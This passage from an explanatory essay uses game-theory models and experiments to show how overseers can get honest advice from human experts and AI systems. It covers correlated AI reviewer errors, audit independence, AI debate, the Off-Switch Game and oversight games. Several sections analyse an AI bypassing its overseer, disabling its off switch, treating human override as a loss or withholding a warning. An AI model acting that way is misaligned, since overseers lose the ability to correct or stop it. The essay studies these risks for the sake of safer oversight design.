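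Real evidence can usually take more than two values. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is then impossible in almost all cases, even with an intermediate prior. In their main examples, an expert whom the evaluator trusts would shade his report towards what she already expects, because an extreme report suggests poor information.

### Looking impartial

An adviser may also worry that the overseer will think he is biased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an impartial adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, now and later. He cares about his reputation only because she will discount his future advice if she suspects him of bias.

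Suppose hazardous and safe proposals are equally common and the adviser's information is right 80% of the time. Half of all advisers are impartial, and the others secretly favour developers and always say "safe". If the impartial advisers are honest, the overseer's probability that her adviser is impartial moves from 50% to the following values.

| Adviser's report | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
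|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 44% | 17% |
| "Hazardous" | 100% | 100% |

An adviser who says a proposal is safe damages his reputation even when he is right, and a false warning improves it. An impartial adviser who believes a proposal is safe therefore has a reason to warn against it. As more impartial advisers do this, warnings carry less information and do less damage to the current decision, which makes false warnings more attractive. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough relative to the current one, the advice becomes completely uninformative.

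The overseer may still gain from judging her advisers, because a biased adviser may sometimes tell the truth to protect his reputation, and she may learn whom to trust later. Morris finds that judging them can leave her better or worse off overall.

The direction of the distortion depends on which bias the advice-seeker suspects. An adviser with a reputation for alarmism would have reason to play down hazards. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) also finds circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the suspect position to improve their reputations.

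Morris's most pessimistic result depends on the decision-maker knowing the adviser's ability. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) shows that if she is unsure of both his ability and his integrity, a strong concern for reputation can lead both biased and unbiased advisers to tell the truth. She then can't tell which advisers are biased, which may hurt her later. The result also requires a prior that is not too extreme, so it offers little help with rare hazards.

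### Why experts don't say "I don't know"

Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, model questions that may be unanswerable. A competent expert learns the answer if there is one, and otherwise learns that there isn't. An incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether one exists.

Suppose half of all experts are competent and 40% of questions are answerable. If everyone were honest, 37.5% of the experts who said "I don't know" would be competent.

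Suppose the overseer later checks only whether the answer was right. If the expert guessed correctly, she becomes certain that he is competent. If he guessed wrong, she learns only that he didn't know, which he would otherwise have admitted. She can't treat a wrong guess as proof of incompetence, because competent experts with unanswerable questions have the same reason to guess. Guessing therefore gives him an expected reputation of at least 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 75%, compared with 37.5% for admitting ignorance. Backus and Little prove that this check never induces experts to admit ignorance if they care almost entirely about their reputation.

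Both types of expert become honest if she also finds out whether the question was answerable. A competent expert who knows that it wasn't can say so and keep his reputation of 50%, whereas a guess would expose him as a bluffer. An incompetent expert who admits ignorance avoids exposure only if the question was unanswerable, so his expected reputation is 0.6 × 50% = 30%. If he guesses, he avoids exposure only if the question was answerable and his guess is right, which lowers his expected reputation to 0.4 × 60% = 24%.

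If 60% of questions were answerable, an incompetent expert would expect a reputation of 20% from honesty and 36% from guessing, so he would guess at least sometimes. Competent experts would still admit ignorance. Experts are all fully honest only if the answerable share is at most c/(c + g), where c is the share of competent experts and g is the chance that the likelier answer is right. That limit is 45% here. It falls to about 34% if "safe" is right 95% of the time, as in the running example.

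Experts who care only about their reputation have no reason to reveal what they know about the answer if the only check is whether the question is answerable. Caring even slightly about the decision can give them a reason, although the limit in the example drops to a third.

Backus and Little suggest that other experts could check whether a question was feasible without trying to answer it themselves. For example, a second specialist might assess whether the available tests could have revealed a particular hidden ability in an AI system. This assumes that competent people can recognise an unanswerable question, which is doubtful in a young field.

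### Distrust of steady advice and of changed advice

Experts who give advice more than once may look biased if they never change it and ignorant if they revise it. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, tested this with 262 participants recruited at Waseda University in Japan.

The computer chose a red or a blue pot, which stayed the same for all 10 or 20 rounds. Three of the pot's five balls matched its colour. In each round, an adviser drew three balls with replacement and told a guesser "red" or "blue", and the guesser then guessed the pot's colour. Depending on the condition, the adviser was unbiased with probability 50%, 80% or 100%. A biased adviser earned money whenever the guesser guessed one particular colour.

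In the model's equilibrium, a guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, because it might be honest and can't be worse than a coin toss. But when human advisers might be biased, guessers followed them only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to comply when the advice had just changed or when the adviser had repeated the same colour for many rounds. When they knew that the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to comply, but changes still did. This supports the idea that repetition makes guessers suspect bias, while changes make them doubt the adviser's knowledge.

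Some distrust of revisions was reasonable, because unbiased human advisers mostly reported the majority colour of their latest three balls and neglected earlier draws. If such an adviser says "red" three times and then "blue", there is still about a 77% chance that the pot is red. Kamijo and colleagues argue that this habit can't explain the distrust of repeated advice, since repeated draws of one colour are good evidence.

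In other conditions, a computer program gave the advice. Compliance was about 6 percentage points higher than with human advisers (standard error 3.5). For advice from biased advisers, the difference was 15 points (standard error 6.7). Guessers still penalised a possibly biased program for changing its advice. The program followed simple rules that the participants knew, including a 10% error rate. People might place less trust in an AI whose aims and methods are unclear.

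Some guessers with human advisers also drew a ball of their own each round. They were no less accurate than those who didn't, and their own draws helped them reject wrong advice. In the models of the previous section, by contrast, an overseer's private information can make her adviser less candid and leave her worse off.

### The overseer's own reputation

An overseer who wants to look competent may ask for too little advice. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, finds that decision-makers with career concerns contradict the prior evidence and other people's recommendations too often. Some don't consult anyone even when advice is free. Because advisers expect the decision-maker to contradict them too often, they may distort their advice even if they care only about the outcome. An earlier version, *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), reaches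 these results without assuming that the decision-maker and adviser compete for wages or a future job.

In *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, Catonini and Stepanov (2019) describe one reason an overseer might avoid good advice. She is likely to follow it whatever she privately believes, so nobody credits her ability when the decision turns out well.

They also show that an overseer can care too little about her reputation. Suppose her usual check leaves a 29.6% chance of a hazard after a flag, and she consults an expert who cares about his reputation and is right 90% of the time. He is honest only if he starts from a hazard probability between 10% and 90%. If she asks him about every proposal, he starts from 5% and always says "safe". If he knows she asks only about flagged proposals, he starts from 29.6% and tells the truth. Her loss then falls from 1.95 to about 1.50 per proposal.

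However, honest advice on an unflagged proposal would also help her a little, so if asking has no drawback, she is tempted to ask about everything. In Catonini and Stepanov's model, a moderate concern for her reputation restrains her. When her own evidence agrees with what everyone already expects, she prefers to show confidence by not asking. If she cares too much about looking competent, she stops asking altogether. In the running example, she could get the same benefit by sending the expert the check's log, if she can't fake it.

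Several studies cited by Catonini and Stepanov found that people hesitate to ask for advice because they fear looking incompetent. In experiments that Alison Wood Brooks and colleagues published in 2015, this fear was largely mistaken, as participants rated people who sought advice as more competent than people who didn't. The effect was stronger when the task was hard and when the rater was the person asked for advice. An overseer who seeks advice may therefore impress the expert she consults more than she impresses a superior who is watching.

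### Reporting formats that help

An overseer can ask for a probability instead of a verdict. The expert in the running example could then say "17%" and let her apply her own 9.1% threshold. But if he cares only about looking competent, the extra detail may not be credible. In *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999), experts can choose from an unlimited range of messages, but they use at most two in the most informative equilibrium. These messages reveal the direction of the experts' evidence but not its strength.

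A scoring rule gives the expert a reason to be exact. It is a formula, fixed in advance, that rewards a stated probability according to what happens. One common rule charges a penalty of (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the proposal proves hazardous and 0 if it doesn't. If the expert believes the probability is h, his expected penalty is

h(1 − h) + (r − h)²,

which is lowest when r equals h. With a belief of 17.4%, he expects a penalty of 0.144 if he is honest and 0.159 if he repeats the 5% prior.

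This difference is small, so a concern for reputation can easily outweigh it. In the example with better and worse experts, an expert who hides a warning sign improves his expected reputation by 31 percentage points. Hiding it by reporting the 1.3% that would follow a reassuring sign raises his expected penalty by only 0.026. For him to report honestly, a full point of penalty would have to matter to him about 12 times as much as the difference between a certainly good and a certainly bad reputation.

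The overseer could instead pay a bonus for every warning, right or wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a payment based on the report alone can restore honesty. In this example, the bonus must be worth between 31 and 46 percentage points of reputation to the adviser. With a smaller bonus he would still hide warning signs, and with a larger one he would invent them.

Scoring an expert also requires knowing the outcome, and an overseer who blocks a proposal may never learn whether it was hazardous. In *Reputation, Cheap Talk and Delegation* (Sanyal and Sengupta, 2005), keeping the status quo reveals nothing about the truth, which tempts uninformed experts to recommend it. A scored expert could hide his ignorance by giving warnings that nobody tests. To prevent this, the overseer could test a random sample of blocked proposals in a setting where they can do no harm.

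Private reports can help when an expert worries about how outsiders, such as colleagues or the public, see him, because he can revise his view or admit doubt without looking ignorant to them. Outsiders could still see how the decisions turned out. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes this kind of information, about the consequences of an expert's action, from information about the action itself. But privacy doesn't solve Morris's problem, because the person who suspects the adviser of bias is the overseer who reads his report. Bringing in a new overseer who knew nothing of his past advice would remove his motive to distort his advice, but she would also have no record for identifying a biased adviser.

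## Are several advisers more reliable than one?

An overseer who doubts one adviser can ask another. A second opinion can catch honest mistakes and expose an adviser who slants the truth, but these purposes often call for different advisers. An adviser with independent knowledge is best for catching mistakes, but a lie is easiest to detect when the second adviser knows exactly the same facts as the first.

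### Honest mistakes that coincide

Suppose two honest reviewers each miss 10% of hazards. If their errors are independent, both miss the same hazard only 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each reviewer's miss rate. A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance to 5.5%. With a correlation of 1 it is 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

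In the running example, where 5% of proposals are hazardous, suppose each reviewer also wrongly flags 10% of safe proposals. With one reviewer, the overseer loses 1.45 per proposal. With two, a split verdict leaves the probability of a hazard at 5%, so she approves the proposal and blocks only those that both reviewers flag. Her loss falls to 1.05 if the errors are independent, but only to 1.25 if both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation halves the value of the second reviewer. (In both cases she approves more hazards than she did with one reviewer, and more than makes up for it with fewer false alarms.)

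More reviewers don't solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey sampling, in which n correlated reviewers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, this never exceeds two, however many reviewers the overseer adds. They cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

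However, the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how often a whole panel will fail. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations for a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44. In one, about 4.6% of hazards go unnoticed by every reviewer of this kind. In the other, hazards vary gradually in difficulty, and with enough reviewers, someone will notice almost any of them.

| Reviewers | All miss, if some hazards fool everyone | All miss, if difficulty varies gradually |
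|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

An overseer who has tested her reviewers only in pairs can't tell which column applies to her. She would need to give the same cases to at least three of them.

### How similar are AI models' mistakes?

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that models that fail a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right about 98% of the time.

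*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, which by the formula above makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations between human forecasters' errors usually range from 0.1 to 0.3. Some shared error is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability.

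GPT-4o is also no longer a current model, but better models may not make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In one extreme case, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

These figures come from exams and forecasts. The correlation between AI reviewers looking for safety hazards could be higher or lower.

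### Grading an auditor's independence

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the system it reviews is likely to share that system's blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system, and how hard the evidence is to tamper with. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 if it ran the system's own model and relied on the system's own account of what it did.

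To illustrate the effect of a shared model, they assume that each AI misses 10% of faults and that a reviewer from the same model family owes 90% of its misses to causes it shares with the system. That reviewer catches only 9.9% of the faults the system missed, while a fully independent one would catch 90%. For a reviewer built on another company's model, they instead use the figure from the nine AI judges, and the reviewer catches about 51%.

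They also assume that a company's internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and an outside firm 90%. An internal team that uses another company's model and tamper-proof records then surfaces at least about 31% of every kind of fault they consider. They put this at 52% if the team combines models from several companies with a fixed, rule-based check. An outside firm that uses the company's own model surfaces only 9% of most kinds. On these numbers, changing the model matters more than changing the employer. But the numbers are mostly assumptions, and the nine judges were grading text rather than auditing anything. (A later section looks at how AI companies choose their outside evaluators.)

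### When a second adviser makes the first less honest

A second adviser with interests of its own can also affect what the first one says. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader's choice of advisers with a model that fits the trial example. The best number of users, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 million. The overseer and each adviser run separate tests and see only their own results. Each test succeeds with probability x, measured in millions. The overseer loses 1/18, or 0.056, if she relies on her own test. One honest adviser reduces her loss to 0.042, and two reduce it to 0.033.

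When the overseer consults one adviser, it will be honest if it wants at most 125,000 more users than she does. When she consults two, the limit drops to 100,000 for each. A second adviser's report makes exaggeration safer, as the overseer's own research did in an earlier section, because she changes her decision less in response to any one report.

She may therefore have to choose between them. Suppose one adviser has a small bias, wanting only 20,000 extra users, but misreads its test 10% of the time. The other has a larger bias but always reads its test correctly. If consulting takes little effort, the formulas from Migrow and colleagues give the following choices.

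| Bias of the better-informed adviser | Whom to consult | Overseer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 110,000 users | Both | 0.037 |
| About 110,000 to 125,000 | Only the better-informed adviser | 0.042 |
| Above 125,000 | Only the adviser with the small bias | 0.047 |

In the middle row, she drops the adviser whose aims are closer to her own, because its presence would stop the better-informed one from being honest. She could keep both over part of this range if the less biased adviser were sometimes uninformative. Migrow and colleagues suspect that a second adviser instead encourages honesty when advisers compete for a good reputation, since each then has to worry that the other's report will show it to be wrong.

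### Comparing advisers who know the same facts

In that model, two honest advisers can disagree because their tests came out differently, so disagreement doesn't prove that either lied. If both instead know x exactly, the overseer can compare their reports. Suppose one wants 100,000 more users than she does and the other wants 200,000 more. She asks them separately and acts on the lower number. Neither can enlarge the trial by exaggerating alone, and neither wants to shrink it, so both can tell the truth. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show that a rule of this kind works whenever the advisers' biases point in the same direction.

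The rule fails if the second adviser hears the first. The first can add 100,000 users to the true number, and the second, who wants even more, has no reason to object. *A model of expertise* (2001), by Krishna and Morgan, analyses experts who speak in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed. The decision-maker still doesn't learn everything in that case, though she may if the experts can then rebut each other.

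Opposed advisers are harder to handle when she asks them separately. Suppose one wants 100,000 more users than she does and the other 100,000 fewer, and they report 600,000 and 500,000. One of them is lying, but she doesn't know which. Any decision between 400,000 and 700,000 would reward one of the two possible liars. To keep both honest, she would have to choose a number outside that range, more extreme than either report. That is a strange response to a small disagreement, and it would hurt her if the advisers could make honest mistakes.

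*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) gives a more practical result for yes-or-no decisions. Its advisers know the truth and can lie, but the larger the lie, the more it hurts them. The best simple arrangement is to hear two opposed advisers in public, one after the other. The first report sets a burden of proof for the second adviser, who can overturn it only with a claim too extreme to be worth faking, so both tell the truth. Private consultation can also produce honest reports, but it fails if the advisers agree on a story beforehand.

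All of this depends on how much effort and risk lying involves. A company that fabricates data spends staff time on it and risks penalties. If an AI can write a convincing false report with almost no effort or risk, its reports are closer to cheap talk, for which Vaccari finds no arrangement that always leads to the right decision.

### Questions with several parts

The overseer may also be able to ask each adviser only about matters on which it has no reason to mislead her. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proves that two biased experts can generally reveal everything about a question with several dimensions, however large their biases.

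Ambrus and Takahashi explain this with a budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend too much on the military. The policymaker bases military spending on the left-wing analyst's report and education spending on the right-wing analyst's report, and healthcare gets the rest. The right-wing analyst can therefore only move money between education and healthcare, and she agrees with the policymaker on how to divide it between those two. The left-wing analyst can only move money between the military and healthcare, and also agrees with the policymaker on that split.

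Because spending can't be negative, the policymaker can't follow both analysts if one recommends 70% of the budget for education and the other recommends 50% for the military. At least one has lied, and she needs a response that wouldn't reward whichever one lied. Ambrus and Takahashi show that such a response always exists if the biases are small relative to the range of possible decisions. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, no such response exists, and the analysts can't both be fully honest.

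An overseer of AI would face similar limits, since neither spending on safety testing nor the number of users can fall below zero. She would also need to know the direction of each adviser's bias. It may be reasonable to assume she knows this for a developer, but not for an AI whose aims she is trying to find out.

### Paying for both sides of the case

Advisers often have to look for evidence before they can report it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to split this work between two people who each argue one side, instead of asking one person for a balanced report. The following invented numbers illustrate the argument.

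Suppose an overseer can approve a system, block it or allow a limited trial. One search may find proof of a benefit, and another may find proof of a danger. Each search costs 1 and succeeds 25% of the time. She approves if there is proof only of the benefit, blocks if there is proof only of the danger, and otherwise allows the trial. She can't see how hard anyone searched, so she pays according to the decision.

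If she hires one investigator and pays him whenever the outcome isn't the trial, he is tempted to stop after one search, because a second success would cancel the first. To make both searches worthwhile, she has to pay him 8 whenever the outcome isn't the trial, or 3 on average. If she hires two advocates and pays each about 5.3 when their side wins, both will search, and she pays only 2 on average, which just covers the cost of the searches. If each search succeeded half the time, no payment of this kind would persuade a single investigator to do both.

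In this model, advocates can hide evidence that hurts their side, but they can't forge evidence. Concealment matters less when an opponent with comparable access and resources is looking for the same evidence. If a developer has a large staff and its critic has two weeks and a limited interface, the critic's failure to find a danger is only weak evidence that there is none.

### Experts who choose the same test

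Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, study two experts with identical interests who choose what to learn. The decision-maker sees which tests they choose but not the results. If both choose the same test, they see the same result, so conflicting reports prove that one of them lied.

In an earlier example, 30% of proposals were hazardous, and the developer's ideal test passed every safe proposal and 23% of the hazardous ones. The developer had to report the result honestly. Suppose instead that nobody can enforce honesty, and the overseer consults one expert who wants every proposal approved. The expert would always report a pass, so the overseer would ignore him. If she asks two such experts, she can block any proposal on which they disagree. If one expert honestly reports a failed test, the other can't get the proposal approved by lying, so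 both can be honest.

The experts still choose the test that suits them, so the overseer is no better off than if she blocked everything. Atakan and colleagues prove that experts with the same interests can always do as well in equilibrium as if they were bound to report honestly. The overseer can do better in another equilibrium, where she ignores the experts unless they both run a stricter test. They comply because they would rather have some proposals approved than none.

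The argument for this kind of cross-check assumes that each expert, when considering a lie, expects the other to be honest. But two copies of one AI are likely to lie on the same occasions, and their reports would still match. Copies may otherwise suit the cross-check well, because they can read the same logs and should reach the same conclusion.

### AI debate and consultancy

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two copies of an AI argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer. Debaters are advisers with exactly opposed interests. If their arguments were cheap talk, the judge would learn nothing, because each debater could make the same case whichever answer was true. Debate can help only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, for example because the judge can check quotations or because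 an opponent can point out a flaw.

Early experiments with debate were encouraging. Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge difficult questions about a text they hadn't read, while debaters who had read it argued and quoted from it. The judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single consultant. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar task. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker language models 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without arguments. Khan and colleagues also found that more capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

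However, consultancy is an easy baseline to beat in these experiments. The researchers told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always deferred would be right only 50% of the time. A real AI usually argues for the answer it considers best. If that answer is right 75% of the time, a judge who always defers will also be right 75% of the time, and an oversight method has to beat that.

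*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people under these more realistic conditions. Its 192 participants answered questions that were hard for non-specialists, with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Half read its arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, although it made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. That could still be useful to an overseer for whom a missed hazard is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

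In a second study, participants researched the AI's answers online, and half of them also received research guidance from the same AI. The guidance gave them no overall advantage either. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the AI on the rest. This strategy will help less as AI models learn what people know. The models in all of these experiments were much weaker than those of 2026, so the results provide little evidence about a judge who faces a far more capable debater.

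### A second opinion that the adviser can predict

People who receive official advice can now easily ask an AI assistant as well. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an institution's adviser who takes this into account. The adviser can ask the assistant the same question, and so knows what it would tell the user, but not whether the user will ask.

Suppose a user expects the best trial size to be 500,000 people, and the adviser wants her to choose that number. The assistant recommends 800,000. The user averages her own estimate and all the recommendations she receives.

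| Chance that she asks the assistant | Adviser recommends | Her decision without the assistant | Her decision with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500,000 | 500,000 | – |
| 60% | 380,000 | 440,000 | 560,000 |
| 100% | 200,000 | – | 500,000 |

The more people use the assistant, the further the adviser shifts its recommendation away from the assistant's. If she always asks the assistant, the adviser cancels the assistant's influence completely. The adviser's expected loss is highest when she asks only some of the time (60%, with these weights), because it has to give the same recommendation whether or not she asks.

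The adviser may aim for the truth or for its own interest. If it aims for the truth and the assistant is wrong, its adjustment protects users who also ask the assistant but misleads those who trust the adviser alone. If the adviser is biased and the assistant is right, a second opinion does not protect a user who always asks for one.

This adviser can steer the user only because she takes its recommendation at face value. If she knew that it was compensating for the assistant, she could correct for that, and the adviser would have to adjust in turn. To steer her, it also has to predict the assistant's answer. An overseer who wants a second opinion as protection should therefore seek one that her first adviser can't predict, such as the result of a private test or the view of a specialist it hasn't heard from.

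## What happens when the AI decides whether to ask its overseer?

In the models so far, the overseer decides whether to consult anyone. But a software agent often works alone until it decides to stop and ask her. She may never hear about the choices it makes without asking, so her control depends on whether it has good reasons to ask.

### The Off-Switch Game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), an AI can switch itself off, propose an action to its overseer and let her decide, or bypass her and act immediately, for example by disabling its off switch. The AI wants only what is good for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

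Suppose a proposal is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 70% and −15 with probability 30%. She knows which value it has, but the AI doesn't. Switching the AI off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- Asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she stops the proposal when it is bad for her.

The AI gains 4.5 by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such an AI never loses by letting a rational overseer decide, and that it gains whenever the proposal might be either good or bad for her. If she stops the AI, stopping is also best by the AI's own aims.

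Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer chooses wrongly with probability ε, regardless of the proposal's value, asking is worth 7 − 11.5ε. This is less than 2.5, the value of acting without asking, once she errs more than about 39% of the time. The more confident the AI is in its proposal, the fewer errors it should tolerate. If it thinks the proposal is good with probability 95%, it should ask only an overseer who errs less than about 7% of the time, and if it is certain, only one who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

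The kind of error matters too. If the overseer approves everything, asking is worth 2.5, the same as acting, so the slightest cost of asking is enough to deter the AI. In the main model of error, she errs more often when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about the proposal's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from asking is

σ²s − |μ|c,

where s is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the proposal's value, and c is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The second term is what the AI would lose if she overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because her decisions follow the proposal's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

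An AI that is too unsure asks when it would do better to act, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Suppose the overseer errs 20% of the time and the proposal has a 95% chance of being good, but the AI estimates 70%. The AI asks, which has an expected value of 7.45, when acting would have been worth 8.75. If the AI instead estimates 95% when the true probability is 70%, it acts, which is worth 2.5, when asking would have been worth 4.7.

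The result also assumes that the AI can learn what the overseer wants only from her decision. If it could learn this another way, it would do better to bypass an overseer who errs 20% of the time and decide once it knows what she wants, which is worth 7. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a serious limit on the result, and argues that an AI that regards its goal as settled will count human override as a loss.

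### When the AI sees something she doesn't

The overseer in the Off-Switch Game knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep the others, including the shared goal. In their main example, an AI has code for deleting some files. It can see whether the code is old or new, but only the overseer knows which version of the operating system she has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

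| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the overseer refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So an AI that shares its overseer's goal may bypass her even though she makes no mistakes.

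The AI can ask less often when the overseer knows more. In a variant with three system versions, the AI should ask about both types of code if the overseer knows only the first digit of her version. If she knows the full version, the AI should ask about one type and run the other without asking, and the average value rises from 1 to 1.33. Her extra knowledge is most useful when she can also tell which type of code she is judging, and a question tells her that only if the AI asks about just one type.

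If the AI can report everything it has seen to its overseer, the pair lose nothing when it always lets her decide. This may not hold if its report is limited. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the AI one more possible message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. They also caution that the shared payoff may leave out some of what the overseer cares about, so the outcome with the highest payoff isn't always the one she should want.

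These models assign no cost to asking. If they did, the AI in the first example should not ask when the interruption costs more than 4.5. The cost also depends on which other agents are waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention and can also search for answers themselves. It shows that ranking the questions by scoring each agent separately cannot always give the best order, because each answer delays the others. It also finds that an agent with other work may do better to ask early and keep working while it waits. In simulations, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

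### The Oversight Game

The Oversight Game, in which the AI acts or asks while the human trusts or oversees, includes such costs. The overseer can correct a proposal only if the AI asks and she oversees. In the version that Overman and Bayati tested, both sides receive the same reward: a large penalty for an unsafe action, and small penalties for each question and each act of oversight. With the penalties from their first experiment (50, 0.1 and 0.1), and if oversight always prevents the unsafe action, a single decision has these payoffs:

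| AI | Overseer | Unsafe proposal | Safe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Trusts | −50 | 0 |
| Acts | Oversees | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| Asks | Trusts | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| Asks | Oversees | −0.2 | −0.2 |

For an unsafe proposal, it is an equilibrium for the AI to ask and the overseer to oversee, but it is also an equilibrium for the AI to act without asking and the overseer to trust it. If the overseer is going to trust the AI, asking only adds 0.1 to the loss, and if the AI isn't going to ask, the overseer's readiness to oversee also only adds 0.1. With these numbers, the bad equilibrium, in which the AI acts and the overseer trusts it, is fragile because she should oversee unsafe proposals if she thinks there is more than a 0.2% chance that the AI will ask about them.

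Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy for the AI doesn't harm the human. The first is that the game has a shared "potential" Φ, so that each side's long-run value splits into two parts:

- AI's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the overseer's strategy
- Overseer's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's strategy

The second condition is that the overseer's separate term doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to acting, which means she doesn't benefit from questions except through Φ. Suppose the AI gains from making this switch in some situation. The overseer's strategy is the same, so the AI's separate term hasn't changed and Φ must have risen. The overseer's separate term hasn't fallen, so she is no worse off.

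Both conditions hold if the AI and the overseer have the same reward. But the theorem compares acting with only one alternative, which is asking the same overseer. If she would have trusted the AI anyway, then when the AI switches from asking to acting on an unsafe proposal, each side's payoff rises from −50.1 to −50, and the unsafe action still goes ahead.

In the first experiment, researchers put lava in the way of an AI that had learned an efficient route across a grid. When the AI asked and the simulated human oversaw, the program replaced the AI's move with a random safe one. The AI and the simulated human learned separately by trial and error. Violations fell from about 15% to zero, and both sides ended up intervening on about 28% of steps.

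The second experiment used 144 tasks with software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions were unclear. Language models played both the AI and the human overseer. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer chose to oversee at 99.8% and 2.7%. Two learners can therefore coordinate on the good equilibrium without discussing it. But the training gave them the same reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether a real overseer and AI would share a goal.

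### A robot that doesn't give a warning

In the Oversight Game, both sides can see their situation. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Yunjin Tong gives each side private information and shows how the AI may leave a useful question unasked.

A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator can't see this, and believes there is a 30% chance that the rack is hazardous. For her, the pick is worth +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it is hazardous, so her estimate is

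0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

Stopping the robot is worth 0, so she would let it go ahead. If she doesn't treat a question as evidence, she would do the same after being asked. Asking adds 100 to the loss, so it would only raise the loss from 840 to 940. So the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only about hazardous racks. The operator stops the robot as soon as it asks, and the loss on this pick is 100 instead of 840. Averaged over all cases, the gain is smaller, because only 30% of racks are hazardous and the robot doesn't know what the operator wants. There is a 50% chance that she is someone who would want the pick to go ahead even on a hazardous rack, in which case the question is wasted. The average gain is therefore

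0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

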